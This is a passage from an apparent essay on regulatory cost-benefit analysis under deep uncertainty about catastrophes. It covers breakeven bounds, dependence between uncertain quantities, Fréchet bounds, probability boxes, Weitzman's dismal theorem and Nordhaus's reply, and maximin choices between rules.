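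The agency can also use these figures to judge what it would gain from studying the probability. If research showed that the probability was below 0.4 percent, the licensing rule would fail for every credible cost, share and loss. But even if research showed that it was 10 percent, the bounds alone would not establish that the rule passes, because its benefit could still be as low as $10 billion. To establish that, the agency would also have to learn more about the loss or about what licensing achieves.

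The case for the audit rule depends on the lower limit of the probability. Raising the upper limit from 10 to 50 percent, or cutting it to 1 percent, would leave the rule's lowest net benefit at $10 million. But if the lower limit fell from 0.1 to 0.07 percent, the lowest benefit would be $35 million, less than the highest cost, and the bounds would no longer settle the decision. The agency therefore needs to know whether the probability could be below 1 in 1,250, and can leave unresolved any dispute over whether it is 10 or 50 percent.

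The agency also needs to know whether the share removed could be below 4 percent or the loss below $800 billion, since either alone would bring the lowest benefit under $40 million. The three lower limits are multiplied together, so small errors in the same direction compound. If each limit should have been 8 percent lower, the lowest benefit would be about $39 million. An agency that relies on dominance with such a thin margin should check all its lower limits, including those that nobody has disputed.

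### Can agencies find the limits?

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) questions whether agencies can know the limits of a risk when they know too little to estimate the risk itself. He thinks agencies tend to cut their ranges off too early and so ignore unlikely disasters. His examples include the failures to foresee terrorists flying jets into buildings, a blowout at a deep-water oil well and a tsunami causing a nuclear meltdown. Officials who work closely together may agree too readily, and they may grow complacent after approving similar projects for years without an accident.

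He is probably right about the tendency, but it is a bigger problem for rejecting a rule than for adopting one. If the agency's range leaves out the worst possibilities, the agency may reject a good rule, but that error can't lead it to adopt a bad one. The audit rule would still pass if the worst case were worse than the agency assumed. If licensing cost at least $600 billion, it would fail at every point in the agency's ranges, but only because the agency had capped the loss at $10 trillion. With a cap of $20 trillion, the rule would be undecided again. Since analysts usually understand the largest losses least, an agency should be slower to reject a rule against catastrophe on bounds alone than to adopt one.

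The opposite bias, exaggerating rare dangers, raises the lower limit and can make a rule seem to pass when it should not. Some of the selection effects in the previous section could have this result.

Farber also objects to Sunstein's practice of finding limits by comparing one value with another. Sunstein suggests, for example, that a modest improvement in water quality could hardly be worth as much as a human life, then priced at $9 million. But even a small improvement in a large lake might be worth more than that to a commercial fishery. The $9 million reflects the extra pay that workers demand for slightly riskier jobs and has no obvious connection with the value of clean water. An agency can use such comparisons to gauge scale, but it needs separate evidence before using one to set an upper bound.

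Farber also objects that breakeven analysis encourages agencies to consider only two options, the rule as proposed or no rule. When the prison standards passed the breakeven test so easily, several commentators asked for stricter ones. The Department of Justice refused, partly because some states might not fully carry out expensive standards. Farber finds this a poor reason, since states that did less would also spend less. His objection also applies to the audit rule, which could be better than no rule but worse than another available rule.

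The agency can deal with this by repeating the test for each extra step. Suppose more frequent inspections would cost at most another $30 million and remove at least another 4 percent of the original probability. The extra benefit is then at least $40 million, so the stricter audit also passes on bounds alone. The agency can continue until a step no longer passes, at which point it is back in the undecided case.

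Farber and Sunstein disagree less about dominance than their exchange might suggest. Farber sets out several alternatives to breakeven analysis, some more formal and some purely qualitative, without choosing between them. One is to score a rule by a weighted average of its best and worst expected outcomes. He says this gives the same answer as breakeven analysis when all plausible outcomes fall on one side of the breakeven point, and deals more openly with ranges that straddle it. He is right that Sunstein has no experiments or follow-up studies showing that breakeven analysis improves agencies' decisions.

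### Should the agency give a single number instead?

Masur and Posner, two other law professors, think agencies should be bolder about quantifying costs and benefits. For *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (2016), they collected all 106 major rules that federal agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. The agencies had fully quantified both costs and benefits in only two. In 56 they gave no figure at all for the costs, the benefits or both, and in most of those 56 only the benefits had no figure. The agencies could often have found the missing figures. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, claimed that it could not estimate how long visa applicants spent abroad waiting for a decision, although it processed the visas itself.

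Masur and Posner want agencies to publish a point estimate in every case, say how confident they are in it and revise it as evidence comes in. The estimate can be a guess. In their example, a workplace safety official suspects that a chemical causes cancer, but no one has studied its effect on people. She thinks each of 100 exposed workers has a 1 percent chance of dying from it. That is one expected death, and preventing it is worth $6 million. Preventing headaches adds $10,000. A rule requiring masks would cost $1 million, so it passes. Entering zero for the benefits, as an economist who insists on evidence might, is also a guess, and a worse one, because it ignores what the official has learned from years of dealing with similar chemicals. It would also lead the agency to reject the rule.

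Their own example suggests that the breakeven calculation is useful, although they regard it as "idle" because an agency that adopts a rule must already have some view of the benefits and should just state it. The masks break even if each worker's chance of dying is about 0.17 percent, so an official who puts the chance at 1 percent could be overestimating the danger by a factor of six and still be right to require them. When the estimate is a guess, it helps to know that margin, which can't be worked out from the 1 percent figure alone.

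Point estimates are also less helpful when the range is very wide. For the licensing rule, an official might take the midpoint of every range: a cost of $40 billion, a 30 percent reduction, a loss of $5.5 trillion and a probability of about 5 percent. The benefit is then about $83 billion, and the rule passes. But when the probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, it is just as natural to choose 1 percent, which is ten times the lower limit and a tenth of the upper one. The benefit is then $16.5 billion, and the rule fails. So the result depends on which kind of midpoint the official chooses. An official who knew the danger well could do better than either midpoint, but for many catastrophes nobody has the decades of experience that Masur and Posner give their safety official.

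Their main safeguard against bad guesses is that agencies would check them later, perhaps after one year or five. This could work for school lunches, another of their examples, because researchers can see whether children eat the apples. It would achieve very little for forecasts of catastrophe, because a decade without a catastrophe is at least 90 percent likely at every probability in the invented example. The agency could still check other parts of its analysis, such as what the inspections cost and whether the firms complied.

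Masur and Posner have a stronger case when they object to agencies leaving effects out of the total. The EPA's 2011 mercury rule cost $9.6 billion a year, and the agency put its total benefits at $37 billion or more, so on those figures the lower bound on benefits was enough to justify the rule. But bounds settle a decision only for people who agree on which effects to count, and most of these benefits came from reductions in fine particles. For mercury itself, the EPA had priced only one benefit, about $5 million a year for children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It gave no figures for harm to the heart or the immune system. Opponents compared the $5 million with the $9.6 billion, and the Supreme Court struck the rule down in 2015. The formal reason was that the EPA had not considered costs when it first decided to regulate, but Masur and Posner believe the rule lost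 because of the missing figures. Even a cautious lower bound for each of the other effects would have narrowed the gap between the two numbers.

### What makes a bound trustworthy?

Physicists faced this question around 2000, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing a new particle collider. Some people feared that its collisions could create a "killer strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would absorb ordinary nuclei, grow and eventually consume the Earth. Theorists had strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in nature for billions of years. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should not have survived and more stars should have exploded. One group used the observed rate of exploding stars to conclude that the probability of catastrophe over the collider's ten-year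 life was below 2 in 100 million. The other group used the Moon's survival and put the limit between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious its assumptions were.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objects to using upper bounds on risk as reassurance. The true risk may well be zero, but anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone comes to 120 expected deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance comes to 60,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

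Kent's test is the dominance test applied to a decision to take a risk. At $14.2 million per death, 120 expected deaths come to about $1.7 billion, so the bound settles the decision only if the collider's discoveries are worth more than that. With the weaker bound, they would have to be worth more than $850 billion. These sums leave out future generations. Kent would count them, which could make the loss ten million times larger. He accepts that the benefits of science belong in the comparison. But the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible, and an argument from benefits would show only that it was worth taking.

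Some of the reassurances about the collider were wrong. The first version of the paper that relied on the Moon said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and its authors withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. The other group wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, although its own bound allowed a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed in that time.

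The bounds also depended on assumptions about how strangelets would form, how fast they would move and how stable they would be. Neither group put a figure on its confidence in those assumptions. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have argued that this kind of doubt can matter more than the calculated risk, because the chance that an argument is flawed can be greater than the tiny probability it claims to prove. The full probability of catastrophe has two parts:

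(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the argument gives a risk of 2 in 100 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 10 million, five times the argument's own figure, and brings the total to 12 in 100 million, or 720 expected deaths instead of 120. These inputs are invented, and the risk if the argument is wrong could also be zero, since a flawed argument for safety doesn't make the experiment dangerous. But nobody can defend a bound of 2 in 100 million without being extremely sure of the reasoning behind it. A separate argument for safety helps only if the same mistake would not undermine both. Kent warns that one mistake might undermine both in the collider case, because the bounds from nature relied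 on some of the same physics as the theoretical argument.

The audit rule's lower limit of 0.1 percent is much less sensitive to this problem. If there is a 10 percent chance that the argument for the limit is flawed, and the agency assumes zero risk in that case, the lowest probability falls from 0.1 to 0.09 percent, still above the breakeven point of 0.08 percent. The rule fails this test only if the chance of a flaw is more than 20 percent. Allowing for a possible mistake can multiply a tiny upper limit many times over, but it reduces a lower limit only in proportion to the chance of a mistake.

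Lower limits are harder to find than upper limits, because the fact that an event has never happened can't set a lower limit on its probability. The Moon's survival, for example, sets only an upper limit on the danger from strangelets. To set a lower limit, an agency needs positive evidence that the event can happen and roughly how often. Astronomers have such evidence for asteroids, and Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. For an escaped virus, an agency might start from the number of recorded laboratory accidents and estimate how many could have started an epidemic.

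If an agency has only forecasts to rely on, it has to decide which ones to count. In the 2022 tournament, some superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were close to zero. If the agency's range had to include the lowest forecast anyone gave, the lower bounds on the probability of many catastrophes and on the benefit of preventing them would be practically zero, and no rule with any cost could pass on bounds alone. So the agency has to exclude some forecasts, and it should explain why, for example because the forecaster answered a different question or overlooked a known accident.

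Kent recommends that people agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment and that the debate include experts with no stake in it. Agencies could likewise settle the range for a probability before anyone calculates where a rule breaks even. Critics will be suspicious of an agency that sets a lower limit of 0.1 percent after learning that its rule breaks even at 0.08 percent.

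## How do ranges combine when the quantities depend on each other?

The test in the previous section subtracts the highest cost from the lowest benefit. This gives the true worst case only if the two can occur together. Often they can't, because costs and benefits depend on the same unknown.

Suppose a rule requires factories to fit filters, but nobody knows how many factories there are. Let *c* be the number in thousands, somewhere between 1 and 10. At each factory the filter prevents $8 million of harm and costs $6 million. In billions of dollars, the benefits are 8*c*, between 8 and 80, and the costs are 6*c*, between 6 and 60. The net benefit is 2*c*, between $2 billion and $20 billion, so the rule passes for any number of factories in the range. Subtracting the range of costs from the range of benefits would instead give a net benefit between −$52 billion and $74 billion, and the rule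 would look undecided. The figure of −$52 billion is impossible because it combines the benefits from 1,000 factories with the costs for 10,000.

Now let *c* be a score from 1 to 10 for how well a new type of filter works. A better filter prevents more harm and costs less to run, so benefits are still 8*c* but costs are 6(11 − *c*). The net benefit is 14*c* − 66, which runs from −$52 billion to $74 billion. Simple subtraction gives the right range here because the lowest benefit and the highest cost occur together, when *c* is 1.

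If *c* averages 5.5, the expected net benefit is $11 billion in both cases, because the expected value of a difference equals the difference of the expected values, whether or not the two quantities depend on each other. A shared unknown therefore changes the result for an agency that relies on bounds, but not for one that subtracts expected costs from expected benefits.

### Finding the true range

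*Modeling Correlation and Dependence Among Intervals* (Ferson and Kreinovich, 2006) defines dependence between two ranges as any restriction on which of their values can occur together. Without a restriction, the analyst allows every pairing, as simple subtraction does. The paper calls this "nondependence" to distinguish it from independence in probability theory, which is a claim about how often each pairing occurs. An analyst who knows nothing about the relationship can safely allow every pairing, but can't safely assume independence.

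Restricting which values can occur together can greatly narrow the range of a result. In one example, one quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another between 1 and 11. If every pairing is possible, their product lies between 0 and 11. If the second quantity instead falls linearly from 11 to 1 as the first rises from 0 to 1, the product can't exceed 3.025. It reaches that maximum near the middle of both ranges, while the two ends give products of 0 and 1, so an analyst who checked only the ends would underestimate the maximum.

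When the same unknown appears twice in a formula, the easiest remedy is to rewrite the formula so that it appears once, as when 8*c* − 6*c* becomes 2*c*. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, apply this to the chance that at least one of two independent events occurs. If both probabilities lie between 50 and 90 percent, calculating with ranges in the usual formula, *a* + *b* − *ab*, gives 19 to 155 percent. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) uses each probability once and gives 75 to 99 percent.

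An analyst who can't simplify the formula can split the range into pieces instead. In the factory example, dividing *c* into nine pieces of width 1, subtracting within each piece and combining the results gives −$4 billion to $26 billion. Ninety pieces give $1.4 billion to $20.6 billion, which is narrow enough to show that the rule passes. Because the combined range always contains the true one, the worst a coarse split can do is leave the decision open.

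The same problem arises when an agency compares two rules against one catastrophe. For the audit and licensing rules in the previous section, subtracting one range of net benefits from the other puts licensing anywhere from $160 billion worse than audits to $480 billion better. But the probability and loss are the same for both rules. If the agency first subtracts the shares of the risk that the rules remove, then multiplies the difference by that probability and loss, licensing comes out between $60 billion worse and $430 billion better. This doesn't settle the choice, but it shows that $100 billion of the apparent downside was impossible.

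### Multiplying a probability by a loss

Expected values are safe to subtract but not always to multiply. For a probability *p* and a loss *L*,

E[*pL*] = E[*p*] × E[*L*] + Cov(*p*, *L*)

E is the expected value. The covariance, Cov, is positive if *p* and *L* tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Suppose *p* is either 0.1 percent or 10 percent and *L* is either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, each equally likely. Their averages are 5.05 percent and $5.5 trillion.

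| How *p* and *L* go together | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Independently | $278 billion |
| High with high, low with low | $500 billion |
| High with low | $55 billion |

An agency that knew both averages exactly could still be wrong about the expected loss by a factor of five.

Dependence matters this much only because the ranges are wide. As a share of E[*p*] × E[*L*], the covariance equals the correlation times the two quantities' relative spreads (standard deviation divided by average). The relative spreads here are 98 and 82 percent, so the correction can reach 80 percent in either direction. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues multiply two quantities with relative spreads of only 20 percent each, and the average of the product moves by 4 percent either way, between 48 and 52. Analysts used to ordinary rules may have learned to ignore a correction that is very large for catastrophes.

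The covariance between a catastrophe's probability and its loss could be positive or negative. A virus that spreads more easily is more likely both to escape control and to kill many people, which makes the covariance positive. Differences between forecasters can make it negative. Someone who counts any event with a million deaths as a catastrophe will give a higher probability than someone thinking of 800 million deaths, but will have a smaller average loss in mind. An agency that multiplied the first person's probability by the second person's loss would overstate the danger. It can avoid this mistake by asking each forecaster for both numbers and multiplying them before averaging across forecasters.

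The share of the risk that a rule removes can also depend on the probability. At the midpoints of the ranges, the licensing rule had a benefit of about $83 billion and a cost of $40 billion. But suppose the catastrophe is likely mainly if many firms ignore the law. Licensing might then remove half the risk when *p* is 0.1 percent but only a tenth when *p* is 10 percent. If the two cases are equally likely and the loss is $5.5 trillion, the expected benefit falls to $29 billion, which is less than the cost, even though the average probability and the average share removed haven't changed. If the shares are reversed, so that licensing works best when the danger is greatest, the expected benefit is $138 billion.

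A wider range does not by itself change the expected loss. Suppose a catastrophe would certainly cause a loss of $5.5 trillion. An agency that is sure the probability is 5.05 percent and one that thinks 0.1 and 10 percent equally likely both get an expected loss of $278 billion because, with the loss fixed, the expected loss depends only on the average probability. For a single decision judged by expected value, a wider range with the same average is no reason to do more or less. In practice, widening a range often changes the average. An agency that replaces a firm estimate of 1 percent with "0.1 or 10 percent, equally likely" has raised its average fivefold, although it may think it has only acknowledged more uncertainty.

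### Safeguards that fail together

Many estimates of catastrophic risk combine events, such as the failure of several safeguards, and here an analyst can go wrong by a much larger factor. If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that both occur is *ab* only if they are independent. Without that assumption, the following limits hold:

- The chance that both occur is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.
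- The chance that at least one occurs is at least the larger of *a* and *b* and at most *a* + *b* (or 1, if that is greater).

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after Maurice Fréchet, who proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow them without information about the dependence. Two events can't both occur more often than the rarer one does, and the chance of at least one is greatest when they never coincide. In an example from Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, events with probabilities of 29 and 22 percent could occur together anywhere from 0 to 22 percent of the time, compared with 6.4 percent if they were independent.

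Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards against the release of a virus, and each fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time. If they are not, the figure could be as high as 10 percent, in which case the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event, such as a fire, a flood or a bad batch of parts, disables several components at once. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from power cuts that disable all three. Power cuts then defeat the whole system 1 percent of the time, and separate failures of all three safeguards coincide about 0.07 percent of the time. The total is about 1.1 percent, eleven times the 0.1 percent expected if all failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same power supply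 would only reduce it to 1.0 percent, whereas halving the failures from power cuts would reduce it to about 0.6 percent. An agency that assumed independence would expect the fourth safeguard to cut the risk by a factor of ten, and might well require it instead of a more reliable power supply.

The rarer the failures, the less dependence it takes to make joint failure much more likely than it would be under independence. If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in a million. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, they fail together about one time in 10,000.

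Dependence matters much less to the total when any one of several events is enough to cause a disaster. If five routes to disaster each have a 2 percent chance, their combined chance is between 2 and 10 percent however they depend on each other, and 9.6 percent if they are independent. Assuming independence is therefore nearly the most cautious choice when adding up routes to disaster, but it can badly understate the risk when multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards. Dependence between routes still affects how much a rule reduces the risk. Closing one route lowers the total by 2 percentage points if no two routes ever occur together, but doesn't lower it at all if another route always occurs whenever that one does.

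Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues show both effects in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. In their example, a pump fills a tank with air, and the tank bursts if it is defective, if a certain relay fails, or if the pressure switch and any of three other parts fail together. If all failures are independent, the chance of a burst is 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. With no assumption about dependence, the chance is between 3 and 14 in 100,000. Nearly all of the increase from 3.5 to 14 comes from the pressure switch, which fails once in 10,000 runs. Under independence, the switch and one of the other three parts fail together so rarely that they add almost nothing to the chance of a burst. But if the switch only ever fails when one of those parts does, these joint failures add 10 in 100,000.

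They recommend that analysts make no assumption about dependence by default. This is safe, but an agency can often narrow the range. If the safeguards share a building, a supplier or an inspector, the failure of one is unlikely to make the others more reliable, so the agency can rule out negative dependence. This raises the lower limit on the chance that all three laboratory safeguards fail from 0 to 0.1 percent, while the upper limit stays at 10 percent. A 0.1 percent chance may be enough to justify a cheap rule.

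*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the same weakness in risk models for AI. Some simple models of cyber risk treat the variables as independent or only weakly correlated. A Bayesian network can represent an attack whose later stages depend on the success of earlier ones, because it gives the probability of each event for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. But experts then have to supply many conditional probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that well-calibrated ones are hard to get.

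### Probability boxes

An agency often knows more than a range but less than a full probability distribution. It might judge that the chance of a loss below $1 trillion is between 30 and 60 percent, and that the chance of a loss below $5 trillion is between 70 and 90 percent. Such limits for every size of loss form a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves between which the true cumulative distribution must lie. A plain range is the least informative kind of p-box, and an ordinary distribution is a p-box whose two curves coincide. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) explains how to build p-boxes. Calculating with them is called probability bounds analysis.

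To combine two p-boxes without assuming anything about dependence, the analyst applies the Fréchet bounds at every point. Suppose an agency is at least 90 percent sure that a rule's benefits are $60 billion or more, and at least 90 percent sure that its costs are $50 billion or less. If both hold, the net benefit is at least $10 billion. By the Fréchet bounds, both hold with a probability of at least 90 + 90 − 100 = 80 percent. The agency may also be 97 percent sure that the benefits are at least $55 billion and 88 percent sure that the costs are at most $45 billion. This again guarantees a net benefit of $10 billion, now with a probability of at least 85 percent. In general, for any amount *b*,

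P(net benefit ≥ 10) ≥ P(benefit ≥ *b*) + P(cost ≤ *b* − 10) − 1

The analyst uses the lowest probabilities the p-boxes allow, tries every value of *b*, and keeps the highest result. The analyst then repeats this for every level of net benefit. The upper limit comes from the matching rule for "at least one". A net benefit of $10 billion or more requires either a benefit of at least *b* or a cost of at most *b* − 10, so its probability can't exceed the sum of those two probabilities. The analyst calculates this sum with the highest probabilities the p-boxes allow and keeps the lowest sum across all values of *b*.

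Making no assumption about how quantities depend on each other gives a wider range of results. Suppose two losses are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 trillion. If they are independent, the chance that they total at least $1.8 trillion is 2 percent. If they always rise and fall together, it is 10 percent. If the dependence could take any form, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. It reaches 20 percent if, whenever one loss is above $0.8 trillion, the other is just large enough to bring the total to $1.8 trillion. An analyst who only varied the correlation from −1 to 1 would probably miss this case, and Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues warn against treating perfect correlation as the worst case. Still, such a precise arrangement is hard to explain physically, and an agency that can argue against it is justified in using a narrower range.

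They also point out that if the analyst has only a plain range for one of two quantities, knowing their correlation usually doesn't narrow the p-box for their sum or product. Without a distribution inside the range, the correlation doesn't show where in the range the values fall. An equation linking the two quantities can still help, as it did with the factories.

A p-box can give a range for the expected loss that has no upper limit. If an agency is 99.9 percent sure that a loss would be below $10 trillion but sets no limit on how large it could be in the remaining 0.1 percent of cases, the upper end of the range is infinite. To get a finite figure, the agency needs either a maximum loss or limits on the probability of exceeding each larger loss, and those limits must shrink fast enough as the losses grow.

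### When the loss has no upper limit

The best-known version of this problem is the dismal theorem, which the Harvard economist Weitzman presented in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asks how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one more unit of it in about two hundred years, when climate change may have made everyone much poorer. The argument has four steps.

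1. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is *c*, Weitzman takes the value of an extra unit to be *c*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to people who have a tenth of today's consumption.
2. Let *y* be the logarithm of *c*, so that an extra unit is worth e^(−η*y*). If *y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the expected value is finite. Before discounting for time, it is e^(−ημ + η²*s*²/2).
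3. Nobody knows *s*, so analysts have to infer it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values *s* might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability of an extremely low *y* now shrinks only as a power of its size.
4. As *y* falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, which is faster than any power shrinks. The expected value is therefore infinite, however many observations there are.

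Weitzman obtains the same result for a broad class of starting distributions, not only the normal, and for any utility function in which relative risk aversion stays above some positive number. He doesn't conclude that people should give up everything they have. To get a finite answer, he sets a floor under consumption and derives its height from λ. This parameter is a counterpart of the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, measured in multiples of yearly consumption per person. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1 percent of today's consumption if λ is 100 and 0.1 percent if λ is 1,000. In the formal theorem, the expected value grows without limit as λ does.

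A table with invented probabilities, again using η = 2, shows why the floor matters. Each outcome contributes its probability times the value of an extra unit in that outcome.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Probability, fat tail | Contribution | Probability, thinner tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
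| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

In the fat tail, each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times rarer but adds ten times more to the total. Stopping at 1 percent of today's consumption gives a total of 11, and stopping at 0.1 percent gives 111, so the choice of floor determines the total. In the thinner tail, each tenfold fall is a thousand times rarer, and the total hardly changes after the first row. Weitzman's tail is fatter than either, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. Far enough out, each tenfold fall is hardly rarer than the one before.

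For climate change, he started from 22 studies of how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. He added a rough allowance for gases released by thawing soils, and estimated about a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and about a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and argued that their crudeness is part of the problem.

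### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, thinks the theorem needs much stronger assumptions than Weitzman suggests. In Nordhaus (2010), *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If losing all consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰, which no society would do. This is a good objection to treating the loss as infinite, but Weitzman's floor already makes it finite. The example doesn't refute Weitzman's remaining claim that the sum worth paying depends on where the floor is.

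Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. It describes how bad the future might be, but an agency has to know what a rule would change. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting the choice between rules. In the formula for a rule's benefit, *p* × *r* × *L*, the theorem concerns the tail of *L* and leaves out *r*, the share of the risk removed. This seems to be the most important objection for regulators, although it doesn't help an agency whose rule would reduce the very worst outcomes.

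Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies, which Nordhaus says is correct only if all of them used exactly the same data. The more independent the studies are, the more combining them should narrow the tail. These studies were neither identical nor fully independent, so how wide the tail should be depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to argue that warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide can't exceed about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated such a limit and argued that the damage at very high temperatures would still be almost unlimited, because nobody knows what they would do to an economy.

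Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail of economic losses is from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In the terms of the table, if each tenfold fall in consumption is 10^*a* times rarer, the total is finite when *a* is greater than η. Nordhaus estimated *a* at 4.2 for all large declines, well above the usual values of η, and concluded that the tail was not fat enough for the theorem to apply. For declines of more than 70 percent, however, his estimate was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75. He puts the threshold for η at 1 + *a*, but that formula requires the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he estimated. With the threshold corrected to *a*, the estimate for the worst declines gives little assurance that the total is finite when η is 2. These disasters were also in single countries, which could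 still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so a global catastrophe could well have a fatter tail.

People can also change course as they learn more. Bet On It's *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* relays an account of how Nordhaus tried to produce a catastrophe in his own climate model, defining it as a fall of at least half in consumption per person. The model produced one only when he assumed 10°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, severe damage once warming passed 3°C, and no action by anyone. Even then, people had eighty years to cut emissions to zero. Weitzman warns that long delays between emissions and warming could make such corrections too late. How much learning helps also depends on the danger, since a virus escaping from a laboratory would leave only weeks to respond.

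Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the particular form he gave them. Nordhaus accepts that analysts should take extreme events seriously. Their remaining disagreement is largely about the facts of each danger, and Nordhaus suggests a way to investigate them. Suppose an agency is deciding how far from a fault line people may build. It calculates the best distance while ignoring earthquakes rarer than once in 100 years, then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the answer stays near 100 metres, the tail is irrelevant. If it rises but settles, the tail matters and the agency can still find a best distance. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000 without settling, there is no best distance until somebody sets a limit on the loss.

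### What a cap on the loss does

Capping the possible loss makes the calculation possible, but then people will dispute the cap. An agency might cap the loss from a global catastrophe at one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion, or at the deaths of all 8 billion people valued at $14.2 million each, about $114,000 trillion. If the catastrophe has a 1-in-a-million chance, the expected loss is $100 million with the first cap and $114 billion with the second. The agency should therefore report its result for several caps and state where among them its decision changes.

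The audit rule passes the cost-benefit test with losses capped at $10 trillion. Counting larger losses could only strengthen the case for the rule, provided it doesn't make them more likely, so its supporters don't need to settle the argument between Weitzman and Nordhaus.

The analysis also has to count the catastrophes a rule might cause. Bet On It quotes the science writer Ronald Bailey, who asks why nobody has applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy wrecks civilisation. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the rule, the difference between them is undefined. An agency that caps the losses its rule might prevent has to apply the same cap to the losses its rule might cause, and then compare how much the rule changes the probability of each.

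## How should a regulator choose when the ranges overlap?

The bounds alone were enough to show that the audit rule passes the test, but not to settle whether the licensing rule does. Audits could still be the worse choice, because licensing might do several times as much good. Decision theorists have proposed several criteria for choosing between such options, and these criteria rank the two rules differently.

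Two cases show why. In the low case, the catastrophe is unlikely and comparatively small, and both rules work as badly and cost as much as they could. The high case reverses all of these assumptions. Without a rule, the expected loss is $1 billion in the low case (0.1 percent of $1 trillion) and $1,000 billion in the high case (10 percent of $10 trillion). In the table, which is in billions of dollars, the total expected loss is the expected loss that remains under each option plus the cost of the rule.

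| | No rule | Audit rule | Licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, low case | 0 | 0.01 | −59.9 |
| Net benefit, high case | 0 | 99.99 | 480 |
| Total expected loss, low case | 1 | 0.99 | 60.9 |
| Total expected loss, high case | 1,000 | 900.01 | 520 |

### Maximin

Under maximin, the agency chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. If it measures results by net benefit, the worst are $0 for no rule, $0.01 billion for audits and −$59.9 billion for licensing, so it chooses audits. If it measures them by total expected loss, the worst are $1,000 billion for no rule, $900 billion for audits and $520 billion for licensing, so it chooses licensing.

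The two measures give different answers because only total loss includes the baseline. Net benefit compares each option with having no rule in the same case, so it excludes the extra $999 billion in losses that the high case starts with. Licensing therefore has its worst net benefit in the low case, where the money is wasted, while every option has its largest total loss in the high case, where the catastrophe is likely. An agency would use net benefit if it mainly fears wasting money and total loss if it mainly fears disaster. Ranking the options by expected value gives the same result under either measure, because the baseline adds the same amount to every option's expected loss.

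The result also depends on which quantities move together. The high case assumes that licensing works best when the danger is greatest. Suppose the agency must also allow for a mixed case, in which the danger is just as great but both rules work badly and cost the most. The total expected loss is then $1,000 billion with no rule, $950 billion with audits and $960 billion with licensing. These are the worst results for all three options, and maximin picks audits on either measure. Licensing removes an extra 5 percent of the risk, worth $50 billion, but costs $60 billion. If it cost only $20 billion in the mixed case, its total would be $920 billion and maximin would pick it again. An agency that uses maximin must therefore first decide which combinations are credible.

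All these figures are expected losses. If the agency applied maximin to the possible outcomes instead, the worst outcome under every option would be the $10 trillion catastrophe, because neither rule eliminates the risk. Either rule would add its own cost to that loss, so the agency would choose to do nothing.

### When is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

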